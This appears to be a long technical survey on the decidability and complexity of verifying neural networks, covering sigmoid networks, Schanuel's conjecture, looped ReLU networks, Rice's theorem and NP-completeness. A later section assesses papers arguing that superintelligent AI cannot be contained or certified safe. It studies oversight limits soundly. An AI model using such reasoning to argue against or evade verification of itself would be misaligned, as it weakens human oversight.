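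Wilkie's theorem guarantees that every statement of exponential arithmetic has an equivalent "there exist" statement, but Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm that finds it. They therefore replace e^x with e^(1/(1+x²)), which is easy to build from ln and multiplication. Angus Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that an algorithm can find the equivalent "there exist" statement in arithmetic with this function, and that deciding this arithmetic is enough to decide exponential arithmetic.

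Verification of networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU is decidable if and only if exponential arithmetic is. This equivalence depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. Without it, the three-function combination leaves ln(x) − ln(1 + x), and Isac and colleagues say their proof currently needs NLReLU. Having both sigmoid and tanh doesn't help, because tanh(t) = 2σ(2t) − 1, so a change of weights turns one into the other.

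For networks that use only sigmoid, the paper proves only that a decision procedure for exponential arithmetic would be enough to decide verification. The abstract could be misread as claiming the full equivalence for these networks, because it describes the equivalence as holding for a set of activation functions "including Sigmoid and tanh". If exponential arithmetic is undecidable, verification would be undecidable for networks with NLReLU, but it could still be decidable for sigmoid networks. The queries in the proof are also unusually general. Unlike robustness queries, they allow inputs of unlimited size and properties that link inputs to outputs.

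### One hidden layer

For sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues avoid the exponential problem. Each hidden unit receives a weighted sum of the inputs, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. They replace the variables x1 and x2 with e^(−x1) and e^(−x2), suitably rescaled, which turns every exponential of an input into a product of whole-number powers. Only polynomials remain, so Tarski's procedure applies.

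The biases and the limits on the inputs also appear in exponents, as constants like e^b, and their theorem requires these constants to be rational. But e^r is irrational for every nonzero rational number r. Lindemann proved in the nineteenth century that it is *transcendental*, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. The theorem as stated therefore excludes every network with a nonzero rational bias.

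Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption mild because tiny changes to the network's parameters can satisfy it. But the changed biases would be irrational numbers such as ln(2), and the proof would apply to the changed network. Isac and colleagues cite the result without stating the assumption.

Later work makes the condition unnecessary when the biases and limits are rational. The awkward constants are then all whole-number powers of a single number ξ = e^(1/m), for some whole number m. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti, in *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers*, prove that "there exist" statements of real arithmetic are still decidable when they can also include such a number. Combining this with the change of variables gives a decision procedure for linear properties of one-hidden-layer sigmoid networks with rational weights and biases, where each input ranges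 over an interval with rational endpoints.

The network S shows how this works. Write p for e^z and ξ for √e. Then σ(z) = p/(p + 1) and σ(z − 0.5) = p/(p + ξ), and after clearing the denominators, S > 1/8 becomes

p² + (9 − 7ξ)p + ξ < 0.

A quadratic like this can be negative only if its discriminant is positive. The discriminant here is (9 − 7ξ)² − 4ξ, which factors as (ξ − 1)(49ξ − 81). Since ξ is greater than 1, this is positive only if ξ is greater than 81/49, which is about 1.6531. But √e is about 1.6487, so the inequality has no solution, and S never exceeds 0.125. (Its highest value is about 0.1244, at z = 0.25.)

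The whole problem reduced to comparing √e with a fraction. A program can always finish such a comparison, because √e is transcendental and so can't equal the fraction, and computing enough decimal places shows which is larger.

The method fails when a network has a second hidden layer. For example, a network that computes σ(σ(x)) for x between 0 and 1 has a highest output of σ(σ(1)), about 0.67504. This value involves e raised to the power e/(e + 1). Lindemann's theorem doesn't apply because it covers only algebraic exponents, and e/(e + 1) is transcendental, meaning not algebraic. To be sure that comparing this maximum with a threshold will end, we need to know more about the exponential function.

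### Exact ties

For a property N ≤ c, the hard case is a tie, where the network's highest output is exactly c. If the highest output is above c, the Searcher finds a counterexample. If it is below c, a program can divide the inputs into smaller and smaller pieces and calculate an upper bound on the output for each piece, until every bound is below c. At a tie, the Searcher runs forever, and the bounds may approach c without reaching it.

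The network σ(z) + σ(−z) is a simple example. Its output is exactly 1 for every z, since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so the property that its output is at most 1 is true. Suppose that a verifier bounds each unit separately. When z lies between a and b, σ(z) is at most σ(b) and σ(−z) is at most σ(−a), so the upper bound for the output is

σ(b) + σ(−a) = 1 + σ(b) − σ(a).

This is greater than 1 for every piece, however small. With z between −1 and 1, the bound is about 1.46. Cutting the interval into 2,000 pieces reduces the worst bound to about 1.00025, and a million more cuts would still leave it slightly above 1. The verifier cannot use these bounds to distinguish a tie from a case that just needs a few more cuts.

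Algebra settles this case, because substituting p = e^z turns the output into p/(p + 1) + 1/(p + 1), which simplifies to 1. To decide every query, a program would need to recognise every tie, including those in deep networks where the algebra is much less obvious. It is unclear whether algebra can explain every tie, or whether two complicated exponential expressions can be equal by coincidence.

### Schanuel's conjecture and a procedure that may not always halt

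In the 1960s Stephen Schanuel conjectured, roughly, that such coincidences don't happen. The precise statement uses two kinds of independence. Numbers are *linearly independent* over the rationals if a sum of rational multiples of them is zero only when every coefficient is zero. They are *algebraically independent* if no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients is zero at them. *Schanuel's conjecture* states that if β1, …, βk are linearly independent over the rationals, then some k of the 2k numbers β1, …, βk, e^β1, …, e^βk are algebraically independent.

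Applied to σ(σ(1)), it works like this. The numbers 1 and e/(e + 1) are linearly independent, because e/(e + 1) is irrational. The conjecture then implies that two of these four numbers are algebraically independent:

1, e/(e + 1), e, e^(e/(e + 1)).

The number 1 can't be one of the two, because it is rational. Nor can the pair be e/(e + 1) and e, because each is a rational function of the other. So e^(e/(e + 1)) must be in the pair, which makes it transcendental. Therefore σ(σ(1)) is irrational and can't equal a rational threshold.

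Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that exponential arithmetic is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds for the real numbers. Karimov and colleagues explain the procedure, which centres on a test for "there exist" statements. The test first turns the statement into a single equation in unknowns and their exponentials. (An inequality G < 0 becomes G + e^t = 0 for a new unknown t, because e^t can be any positive number.) If the equation has a solution, it has one that some system of n equations in n unknowns determines and that Newton's method can calculate to any precision. The program lists candidate systems and checks whether the original equation holds exactly at the point each one describes. This check requires detecting an exact zero, and Schanuel's conjecture guarantees that it will finish.

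Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that exponential arithmetic is decidable exactly if a program can always compute a certain whole number η, a condition that looks weaker than the full conjecture. For a given system and an expression to test at its solutions, η must be large enough that the expression is either exactly zero or larger than 1/η in size at each solution of the required kind. Such an η always exists, because the system has only finitely many of these solutions, but nobody has proved that a program can calculate one from the system and the expression. As Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti explain, a program that has η can stop approximating once its error is below 1/(2η). If the approximate value is at most 1/(2η) in size, the true value is zero, and otherwise the approximation has the right sign.

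Berarducci and Gallinaro's new proof leads to a procedure that is easier to describe. They start from a short set of axioms:

- The usual rules for adding, multiplying and comparing numbers hold.
- Every nonempty set of numbers that a formula can define, and that has an upper bound, has a least upper bound.
- e^0 = 1, and the function e^x is its own derivative.

The second item stands for infinitely many axioms, one for each formula, but a program can list them. The rule e^(x+y) = e^x · e^y follows from these axioms. Berarducci and Gallinaro prove that if Schanuel's conjecture holds for the real numbers, the axioms are complete, meaning that every statement of exponential arithmetic can be proved or refuted from them.

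This gives a verifier for sigmoid networks of any depth. The verifier writes the query as a statement and lists every proof from the axioms until one proves the statement or its negation. It answers SAT in the first case and UNSAT in the second. The axioms are true of the real numbers, so everything they prove is true. The verifier therefore never gives a wrong answer, even if Schanuel's conjecture is false. The conjecture matters only for whether the verifier always halts.

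If the axioms turn out to be incomplete, the program will run forever on some statements, though perhaps not on any that describe a network. Suppose the property is N ≤ c for a sigmoid network, with each input confined to an interval with rational endpoints. The program could run forever only if the network's maximum output over these inputs equals c exactly. A finite calculation with error bounds settles every other case, and the axioms are strong enough to justify that calculation.

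A programmer could already write the proof-searching program for sigmoid networks, but nobody has proved that it is a decision procedure. A proof of Schanuel's conjecture would show that it is one, with no change to the program. This differs from the case of knotless graphs, where mathematicians have proved that a decision procedure exists but nobody can write it down. Even if the conjecture were proved, the program for sigmoid networks would be far too slow for engineers to use.

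Schanuel's conjecture was still open in November 2026. In October, Kojelis and Lutz (2026) called it a famous unsolved problem in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, and had to assume it to prove a theorem about networks that process graphs. In November, Iizuka and Konomi (2026) were still assuming a special case about logarithms in *Algebraic independence of regulators of number fields*. They call this case the "weak Schanuel conjecture", a name that others use for Macintyre and Wilkie's condition about computing η.

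Karimov and colleagues report that leading number theorists in the 1970s thought Schanuel's conjecture was very likely true but extremely hard to prove, and that little has changed since. The conjecture would imply that e and π are algebraically independent, but even that remains unproven.

### Allowing a small error

Someone who can accept a slightly weaker answer doesn't need the conjecture. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke developed the idea of *δ-decidability*, in which the user chooses a small positive number δ and the verifier gives one of two answers:

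- **UNSAT**: no allowed input violates the property.
- **δ-SAT**: some input violates the property, or would do so if the conditions in the query were relaxed by δ.

If the property holds but some input comes within δ of violating it, both answers are correct and the verifier may give either. It therefore never has to determine whether two values are exactly equal.

To check a property N ≤ c on a bounded set of inputs, the procedure divides the set into smaller and smaller pieces, calculating an upper bound on N for each piece and testing points, until the highest upper bound u and the highest tested output l differ by less than δ. This always happens eventually, because the network's output changes only a little across a small piece. If u ≤ c, the procedure answers UNSAT. Otherwise u > c, so l > c − δ, and the tested point with output l justifies the answer δ-SAT.

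The maximum of S is about 0.1244, so the property S ≤ 0.125 is true. With δ = 0.0001, the relaxed query is satisfiable only if S can exceed 0.1249. It can't, so the verifier must return UNSAT, which proves the property. With δ = 0.001, the threshold drops to 0.124, which S can exceed, so the verifier may return δ-SAT even though the property is true.

UNSAT still means that no counterexample exists, so a safety engineer can rely on it. δ-SAT is much weaker than SAT because it may not come with a real counterexample. Retrying with smaller values of δ will eventually prove any property that holds with some margin, but if the output can exactly reach the limit, no δ is small enough to guarantee UNSAT. For σ(z) + σ(−z) ≤ 1, the procedure above always answers δ-SAT. An engineer who can accept a limit of 1.001 can verify that instead, using any δ below 0.001.

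Where the error is allowed also matters. Ivanov and colleagues describe δ-decidability as relaxing all the constraints, which in a network can include the equations for individual units. Later layers may magnify these errors, so a δ-SAT answer could come from an output that misses the forbidden set by much more than δ. Isac and colleagues discuss a version that allows error only at the output. They show that adding a few units and one input turns any linear property into a question about whether a single output reaches zero, and the error then applies to that output. They left the relationship between the two versions for future work.

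Ivanov and colleagues used Flow* for their experiments instead of dReach, which has a δ-decidability guarantee but didn't scale as well. Flow* has no such guarantee, but it could handle networks with a few hundred units per layer.

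## Networks run in a loop and arbitrary programs: what undecidability proves

Verification is decidable for a ReLU network that runs once per input. It becomes undecidable when each output is fed back as the next input with no limit on the number of rounds, because a network in such a loop can simulate any computer program. Several authors have used the known limits on analysing programs to argue that nobody can verify advanced AI systems in general. Most of their theorems are correct, but some of their conclusions don't follow from those theorems.

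### The halting problem

Turing proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a program stops on a given input. Suppose a program D could. We could then write a program G that reads the text of any program p and uses D to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. G loops forever if D outputs "yes" and stops if D outputs "no".

When G runs on its own text, it runs forever if D outputs that G stops, and it stops if D outputs that G runs forever. D is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

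The halting problem is semi-decidable, because anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. Whether a program runs forever isn't semi-decidable. If it were, alternating between a procedure that confirms halting and one that confirms running forever would solve the halting problem.

### Which properties Rice's theorem covers

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends Turing's result to a huge range of questions. No algorithm can decide whether a program has a property, provided that:

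- the algorithm has to work for every program in a general-purpose programming language
- the property depends only on which output, if any, the program returns for each input
- some programs have the property and others don't.

One safety property is that a program never returns a number above 0.6. For any program e and input w, we can write a program T that ignores its own input, runs e on w, and then returns 0.7. If e stops on w, T violates the property. If e runs forever on w, T never returns anything, so it satisfies the property. An algorithm that decided the property for every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

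The same construction works for any other property that meets the conditions. If a program that never answers lacks the property, we choose a program q that has it; otherwise, we choose a q that lacks it. The last step of T is then to run q on T's input.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, and some of these are easy to decide, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. The theorem also doesn't cover what a program does before it produces its output, such as deleting a file. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) proves separately that whether a program's actions break a rule is undecidable if some program Q breaks the rule, and if running an unrelated calculation before Q neither breaks the rule nor stops Q from breaking it later. The rule "delete no files in the first thousand steps" doesn't meet the second condition, because the calculation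 could delay Q past the limit. Running a program for a thousand steps on a given input shows whether it obeys that rule on that input.

The theorem's most important feature for neural networks is that it covers *every* program. The proof needs T to run an arbitrary program before it answers, and a ReLU network evaluated once can't do that. This is why we can decide whether a ReLU network's output ever exceeds 0.6, although no algorithm can decide the same question for all programs.

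### Feeding the output back in

A *two-counter machine* is one of the simplest kinds of computer. It has a numbered list of instructions and two counters, a and b, which hold whole numbers of any size. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (unless it is already 0), jump to another line if a counter is 0, or stop the machine. The halting problem is undecidable even for these machines. Here is a small one, which starts at line 0 with both counters at 0:

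```
0: add 1 to a
1: if b = 0, go to line 0
2: stop
```

This machine runs forever, because b stays at 0 and line 1 always jumps back to line 0. A ReLU network can calculate each step. Its inputs are the line number p and the counters a and b, and its outputs are their next values. To detect line 0, it uses a spike like the one in N′:

s0 = ReLU(p + 1) − 2 ReLU(p) + ReLU(p − 1)

This equals 1 when p is 0, and 0 when p is any other whole number. A similar spike, s1, detects line 1. The next values are:

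- a + s0 for the first counter
- b for the second counter
- p + s0 + s1 − 2 ReLU(s1 − b) for the line number.

When p = 1 and b = 0, the last formula gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is the jump back to line 0. Starting from (p, a, b) = (0, 0, 0), the network produces (1, 1, 0), then (0, 1, 0), then (1, 2, 0), and so on. The machine stops if and only if p eventually reaches 2.

In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann give a construction like this for every two-counter machine. They study networks that act as controllers. In each round, the network reads the state of a *plant*, such as a car, and calculates a control signal. The plant's next state depends on its current state and the signal.

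Researchers already knew that a complicated enough plant makes verification undecidable even without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann therefore chose a trivial plant, whose new state is simply the control signal. Whether the system ever reaches a bad state is still undecidable, even with a single starting state and a network that has whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. One hidden layer is enough if the network can have more inputs and outputs, though it then takes seven rounds to do what the six-layer network does in one.

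The problem is decidable again when the number of rounds has a fixed limit. For the trivial plant, ten rounds are equivalent to ten copies of the network joined end to end, which form a ReLU network with more layers.

Without a limit on the number of rounds, the question of whether the system can reach a bad state is semi-decidable for many plants. A ReLU network turns a region bounded by linear inequalities into finitely many such regions. If the plant does the same, a program can calculate exactly which states are possible after one round, after two rounds, and so on, and stop when it finds a bad one. Schilling and Zimmermann prove semi-decidability for a family of plants that includes those switching between several linear rules, which can describe adaptive cruise control.

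### Four numbers between 0 and 1

The counters in that construction can grow without limit, while the inputs of a real network usually stay within a fixed range. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that the problem remains undecidable even with a fixed range. The paper's networks take and return four numbers between 0 and 1 and have at most four units in each hidden layer. Run in a loop, such a network can simulate any Turing machine, including its endless tape of 0s and 1s.

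To store a tape in a single number, they write it in base 4, using the digit 1 for each 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for each 1. A tape that begins 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64 if we ignore the rest of the tape. Numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and those that start with 3 lie between 0.75 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a ReLU network read the first symbol. For example, with x1 = x and x2 = 1 − x, the small network N returns 0 if x starts with the digit 1 and 0.5 if x starts with 3. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the first digit then moves the next symbol to the front. In this example, the result is 4 × 55/64 − 3 = 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4.

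Encoding tapes in ordinary binary wouldn't work, because 0111… and 1000… would both become 0.5. Reading the first symbol would require the output to jump at 0.5, which a ReLU network can't do.

A verification query covers a whole region of inputs, and most points in the region don't encode a tape, because their digits include 0 or 2. The network might reach the target from one of these points by accident. Bournez and colleagues use the fourth number to prevent this. It starts at 0, becomes positive as soon as the simulated machine reads an invalid digit, and never returns to 0. The target region includes only states where it is still 0.

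The query is whether some input in a starting region reaches the target region within T rounds. Its difficulty depends on how T is written. A limit of a million rounds takes a million marks in unary notation, which uses one mark per round, but only 20 digits in binary.

| Limit on rounds | Decidable? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Written in unary | Yes | NP-complete, like queries about ReLU networks evaluated once |
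| Written in binary | Yes | NEXP-complete, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm |
| None | No | Semi-decidable: a program can confirm that the network reaches the target |

A limit on the number of rounds describes the same loops whether it is written in unary or binary. But difficulty is measured against the length of the query, and a limit of 100 binary digits allows about 10^30 rounds. Joining that many copies of the network end to end would produce a network far larger than the query.

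Without a limit, the problem is undecidable even for one fixed network. A *universal* Turing machine can run any program written on its tape, so a network that imitates one can run any program encoded in its starting point. No algorithm can decide for every starting point whether this network ever reaches its target.

The proof depends on exact arithmetic. Each move along the tape can multiply an error by 4, so an error of ε can grow to about 4^k × ε after k moves. Real computers round numbers, and four 64-bit numbers have at most 2^256 possible combinations, or about 10^77. If the next state depends only on these numbers, a run longer than that must repeat a state and then cycle forever. The rounded version is therefore decidable, though checking 10^77 states is impossible in practice.

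Bournez and colleagues also note that their networks have to push nearby points apart to read one digit after another. They believe verification is easier for networks that never increase the distance between two points, but leave the question open.

### Confirming a violation and proving safety

A starting point and a number of rounds are enough to show that a looped network can reach a bad state, since anyone can run the network and check. No such example can show that the network never reaches a bad state, because that claim covers every starting point and every number of rounds.

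The symbols in the title of Kang and Kim's paper refer to this difference. A statement is Σ1 if it has the form "some number passes this test" and Π1 if it has the form "every number passes this test," where the test is one that a program can carry out. "The system can reach a bad state" is Σ1, and "the system is safe" is Π1.

A finite proof can still cover infinitely many rounds. The usual method is to find an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out a violation. For the machine with three lines, "b is 0 and p is either 0 or 1" is an invariant. It is true at (0, 0, 0). Line 0 leads to line 1, line 1 leads back to line 0 because b is 0, and neither line changes b. The machine therefore never reaches line 2. Running the machine could not have proved this, because a keeps growing and so no state ever repeats.

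Suppose a verifier searches for violations and answers "safe" if it finds none within a limit that it calculates from the query. Kang and Kim prove that if the class is undecidable, this verifier answers "safe" for infinitely many unsafe systems. If it made only finitely many mistakes, a table could correct them, and the corrected verifier would decide the class. The result holds however the verifier chooses where to search, even if it uses an AI model trained on every violation ever found.

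The search decides the class if a program can compute how many rounds it must check to find any violation. With rounded arithmetic and 256 bits of state, checking 2^256 rounds from each starting point is enough.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a program whose safety is an open mathematical problem. The program searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and takes a forbidden action if it finds one. It is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved as of November 2026.

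For some other requirements, no algorithm can confirm every violation either. One is that a program must eventually answer every request. A program that hasn't answered yet may be stuck or just slow. Another is that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. If the program has published less so far with one secret than with another, it may not have finished.

### AI models that always halt

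Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume a "judge" program can tell whether any output is acceptable for its input. They argue that even then, no algorithm can determine for every AI model whether all of its outputs are acceptable. This is correct if "AI model" can mean any program, but it doesn't apply to a restricted class such as ReLU networks that run once.

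Melo and colleagues therefore propose building AI systems that are certain to halt. A language model calculates each word or part of a word in a fixed number of steps, but it may keep adding more forever unless its developers set a limit. They suggest a step counter or a built-in mechanism that forces the model into a final state. They write that once halting is decidable, other properties become decidable too.

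Even for programs that halt on every input, questions about their output can be undecidable. Given any program e, we can build another that reads a whole number n, runs e for n steps, and returns 1 if e has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This new program always halts, and it returns 1 for some n if and only if e eventually stops. An algorithm that could decide whether any always-halting program ever returns 1 would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

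The decidable case that Melo and colleagues describe also assumes that inputs have a fixed length of L bits, so a verifier can try all 2^L of them. A single step limit for all inputs would also work, because a program that takes at most a million steps can read at most a million symbols. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what programs do within a time limit must run for essentially the whole limit on some programs.

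Melo and colleagues also suggest an easier method: run the judge on each output and replace any unacceptable one with a safe default, much like replacing every output above 0.6 with 0.6. This guarantees acceptable outputs without any analysis of the model, provided the judge is always right about single outputs and every input has an acceptable default. The guarantee covers only what the judge checks, so if an agent runs the model in a loop, a series of acceptable outputs could still be harmful in combination.

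### The argument about superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument about a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. Containing it would require a program that predicts whether its actions will harm people. To show that no program can always do this, the paper defines a procedure that runs an arbitrary program and then harms people. The procedure does harm if and only if the program halts, so predicting harm in every case would solve the halting problem.

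This proves that no algorithm can recognise every harmful program. To extend this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system must be able to simulate any program and has at least one way of harming people.

In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. The reply accepts that no procedure can check every program for safety, but points out that engineers want to know about particular programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The reply adds that developers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, but that even a system we can analyse in principle may be too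 complex to predict in practice.

The reply is right about what the theorem proves, but focusing on a particular program doesn't always avoid undecidability. The network that simulates a universal machine is a particular network, yet no algorithm can predict what it will do from every starting point. AI agents that write and run their own code could raise the same difficulty, and banning them from running arbitrary programs would make them much less useful.

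A system that can run any program may still have properties that are easy to prove, such as a limit on its output that its last step enforces. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues requires a system that can cause harm after the simulated program stops. If nothing that happens in the simulation can trigger the harmful action, the proof doesn't apply.

### A wider set of limits

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) combines several mathematical results, each with its own assumptions, to argue that no general AI can have a lasting certificate of safety.

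| Result | What it assumes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | The verifier must handle every program, with inputs of unlimited size | Proofs about particular programs, and decision procedures for restricted classes |
| Gödel's incompleteness theorem | The verifier uses one consistent theory that contains arithmetic and has axioms a program can list | A proof of the property in question, unless it is one of those the theory can't settle |
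| Trakhtenbrot's theorem | One certificate must cover finite systems of every size | Checking any one finite system exhaustively |
| PSPACE-hardness | The safety requirement needs a very expressive logic, and P ≠ PSPACE | Slow procedures for every requirement, and faster ones for simpler requirements |
| Undecidability of staying safe | The system's rule for modifying programs makes some safe program unsafe, and a program that never answers counts as unsafe and stays unsafe | Modifications that provably keep a system safe |
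| Evasion of limited checks | The verifier sees only the outputs for finitely many inputs, which the system can anticipate | Verifiers that read the code or the weights |

Gumbau Mezquita's reply to Melo and colleagues is based on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can list every sentence of first-order logic that is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can check any one finite system, but argues that a general AI needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn into. An engineer verifying one machine of known size doesn't need such a guarantee.

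The result about modification applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether a program's safety status stays the same after the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether it will be safe after the next change, but this doesn't follow. Suppose every modification produces a program that never answers, which counts as unsafe. This rule satisfies the theorem's assumptions. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program keeps its status, because that depends on whether the program was safe to begin with. But if we already know it was safe, we know the next version won't be.

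A system can have a lasting certificate while it is still changing, so the broader conclusion that it must first stop is also too strong. For example, a system could keep rewriting everything except a final step that caps its output at 0.6, and its output would never exceed 0.6.

The argument about limited checks holds for testers, as the spiked network N′ showed. It fails for verifiers of ReLU networks, which use the weights and can cover infinitely many inputs with a single linear program. Gumbau Mezquita nevertheless extends the argument to all verifiers, reasoning that none can inspect infinitely many inputs.

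### Complexity and compliance

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) looks for a limit on certifying single interactions. Hasan encodes an input, the AI's output and the policy the AI should follow as one string of bits, x. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity.

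The theorem applies to any proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. Such a system can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n" once n is large enough.

To see why, suppose the system did prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. For any such n, a program could search through all the proofs until it found a proof of such a statement for n, then print the string x in that statement. The program consists of a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. For large n, the program is much shorter than n bits, yet it prints a string whose complexity is supposed to be greater than n, which is a contradiction.

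This proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on compliance. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a proof system can't prove K(x) > n once n is large enough, and adding another claim about x doesn't make the statement easier to prove.

Hasan then concludes, as a corollary, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant strings above any given level of complexity. The corollary omits the requirement to prove that K(x) > n, which was what made the proof impossible.

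A policy that accepts every string beginning with 0 shows that the corollary is false. Hasan's theorem about compliance assumes that complex compliant strings exist, which follows from a "richness" condition: for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) strings of length m comply. Under this policy, exactly half of the strings of each length comply, so the condition holds with d = 1. A 0 followed by a million coin tosses is almost certainly very complex. A verifier can't prove that the string is complex, but it can certify that the string complies by reading the first bit.

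The same is true of any policy that a program can check for a given input and output, such as a minimum stopping distance. Running the check produces a proof of compliance, however complex the string is. Hasan recommends that AI systems attach such a proof to each output. But Hasan also defines certification as the existence of a proof, so if the corollary were true, some compliant outputs would have no proof to attach.

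Pérez-Acle proves a limit of this kind that does hold, for whole programs instead of single interactions. Any finite rulebook that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program only slightly longer than the rulebook. This program contains a copy of the rulebook, searches for an approval of itself, and takes a forbidden action if it finds one. The rulebook can't approve the program, because the approval would make it unsafe. The program therefore searches forever and never does anything forbidden. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that typical programs rarely cause this kind of difficulty, which mostly comes from programs designed to cause it.

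## How hard robustness verification is

Solving one linear program per activation pattern settles any query about a ReLU network that runs once, but a network with 300 ReLU units has 2^300 patterns. Complexity theory classifies decision problems by how fast the necessary work grows with the length of the query, and robustness verification is among those that probably have no algorithm that is fast in every case.

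### P, NP and coNP

A decision problem is in **P** if some algorithm answers all its questions in polynomial time. Linear programming is in P.

A problem is in **NP** if every question whose answer is "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, whose questions are formulas such as

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b).

Each variable is true or false. Each bracket is a *clause* with at most three *literals*, which are variables or negated variables. The question is whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true. Here, setting a and b both to true works, and this choice is a certificate because anyone can check it quickly. Finding such a choice may be much harder, since n variables have 2^n choices.

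A problem is in **coNP** if every question whose answer is "no" has a certificate of this kind. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is in coNP, because a choice of truth values that makes every clause true proves that the answer is "no".

A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time program can translate each question of any NP problem into a question of this one with the same answer. It is *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for everything in NP, and P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. The definition of *coNP-complete* is the same, with coNP in place of NP.

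For ReLU networks and linear properties, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether the property holds is coNP-complete. An algorithm for either problem also solves the other. A counterexample is a short, easily checked proof that a property fails. No known proof system always gives short, easily checked proofs that a property holds, and none exists if NP ≠ coNP.

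### An activation pattern as a certificate

Katz and colleagues stated the NP-completeness result in 2017 and used a counterexample, an input that violates the property, as the certificate. But they didn't show that such an input can always be written down briefly, and a checker can't read a very long number in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange avoided this problem in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) by making the certificate an activation pattern, which has one bit per ReLU unit. The checker writes down the linear program for that pattern and solves it.

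For example, the small network violates N ≤ 0.4, and the pattern "on, off" is a certificate. The checker only has to find a z between 0 and 0.5 that is greater than 0.4.

Sälzer and Lange also supplied the missing argument in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), a longer version of their paper. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one that is short to write down, so every false property has a short counterexample.

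An algorithm that answered these yes-or-no questions quickly could also find counterexamples quickly. It would first check whether a counterexample exists with the first ReLU unit on, then fix that unit as on if so and off otherwise. It would repeat this for each remaining unit. After n checks, it would have a complete on/off pattern, and solving one linear program would then give the counterexample.

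The difficulty here comes only from the ReLU units. If each network in a class has at most 20 of them, it has at most about a million activation patterns, and verification for the class is in P however many inputs the networks have.

### A network that counts satisfied clauses

To prove that verification is NP-hard, we need to translate formulas into networks. The obstacle is that a variable is either true or false, while a network's input can be any real number. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude inputs far from 0 and 1 by requiring

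ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

to be between 0 and a small number ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x between 0 and 1 passes this test. With ε = 0.1, for instance, x = 0.5 gives 0. They replaced the test with ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues later published a different repair.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a network that needs no such test. It has one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The first hidden layer gives each literal a value:

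- value of "a" = 2 ReLU(a − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(a − 1)
- value of "not a" = 2 ReLU(0.5 − a) − 2 ReLU(−a).

These are twice the output of the small network N, with z = a − 0.5 for "a" and z = 0.5 − a for "not a". At least one of the two values is always 0. The value of "a" rises from 0 to 1 as the input rises from 0.5 to 1, and the value of "not a" rises from 0 to 1 as the input falls from 0.5 to 0.

The second hidden layer adds up the values of the literals in each clause. If the total is s, the clause gets the value ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which is s capped at 1. The output M is the sum of the clause values.

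If we add a fourth clause, (not a or not b), to the formula above, no choice of truth values makes the formula true, because each of the four choices makes exactly one clause false. The table gives the clause values and M for several inputs.

| Input (a, b) | a or b | not a or b | a or not b | not a or not b | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
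| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
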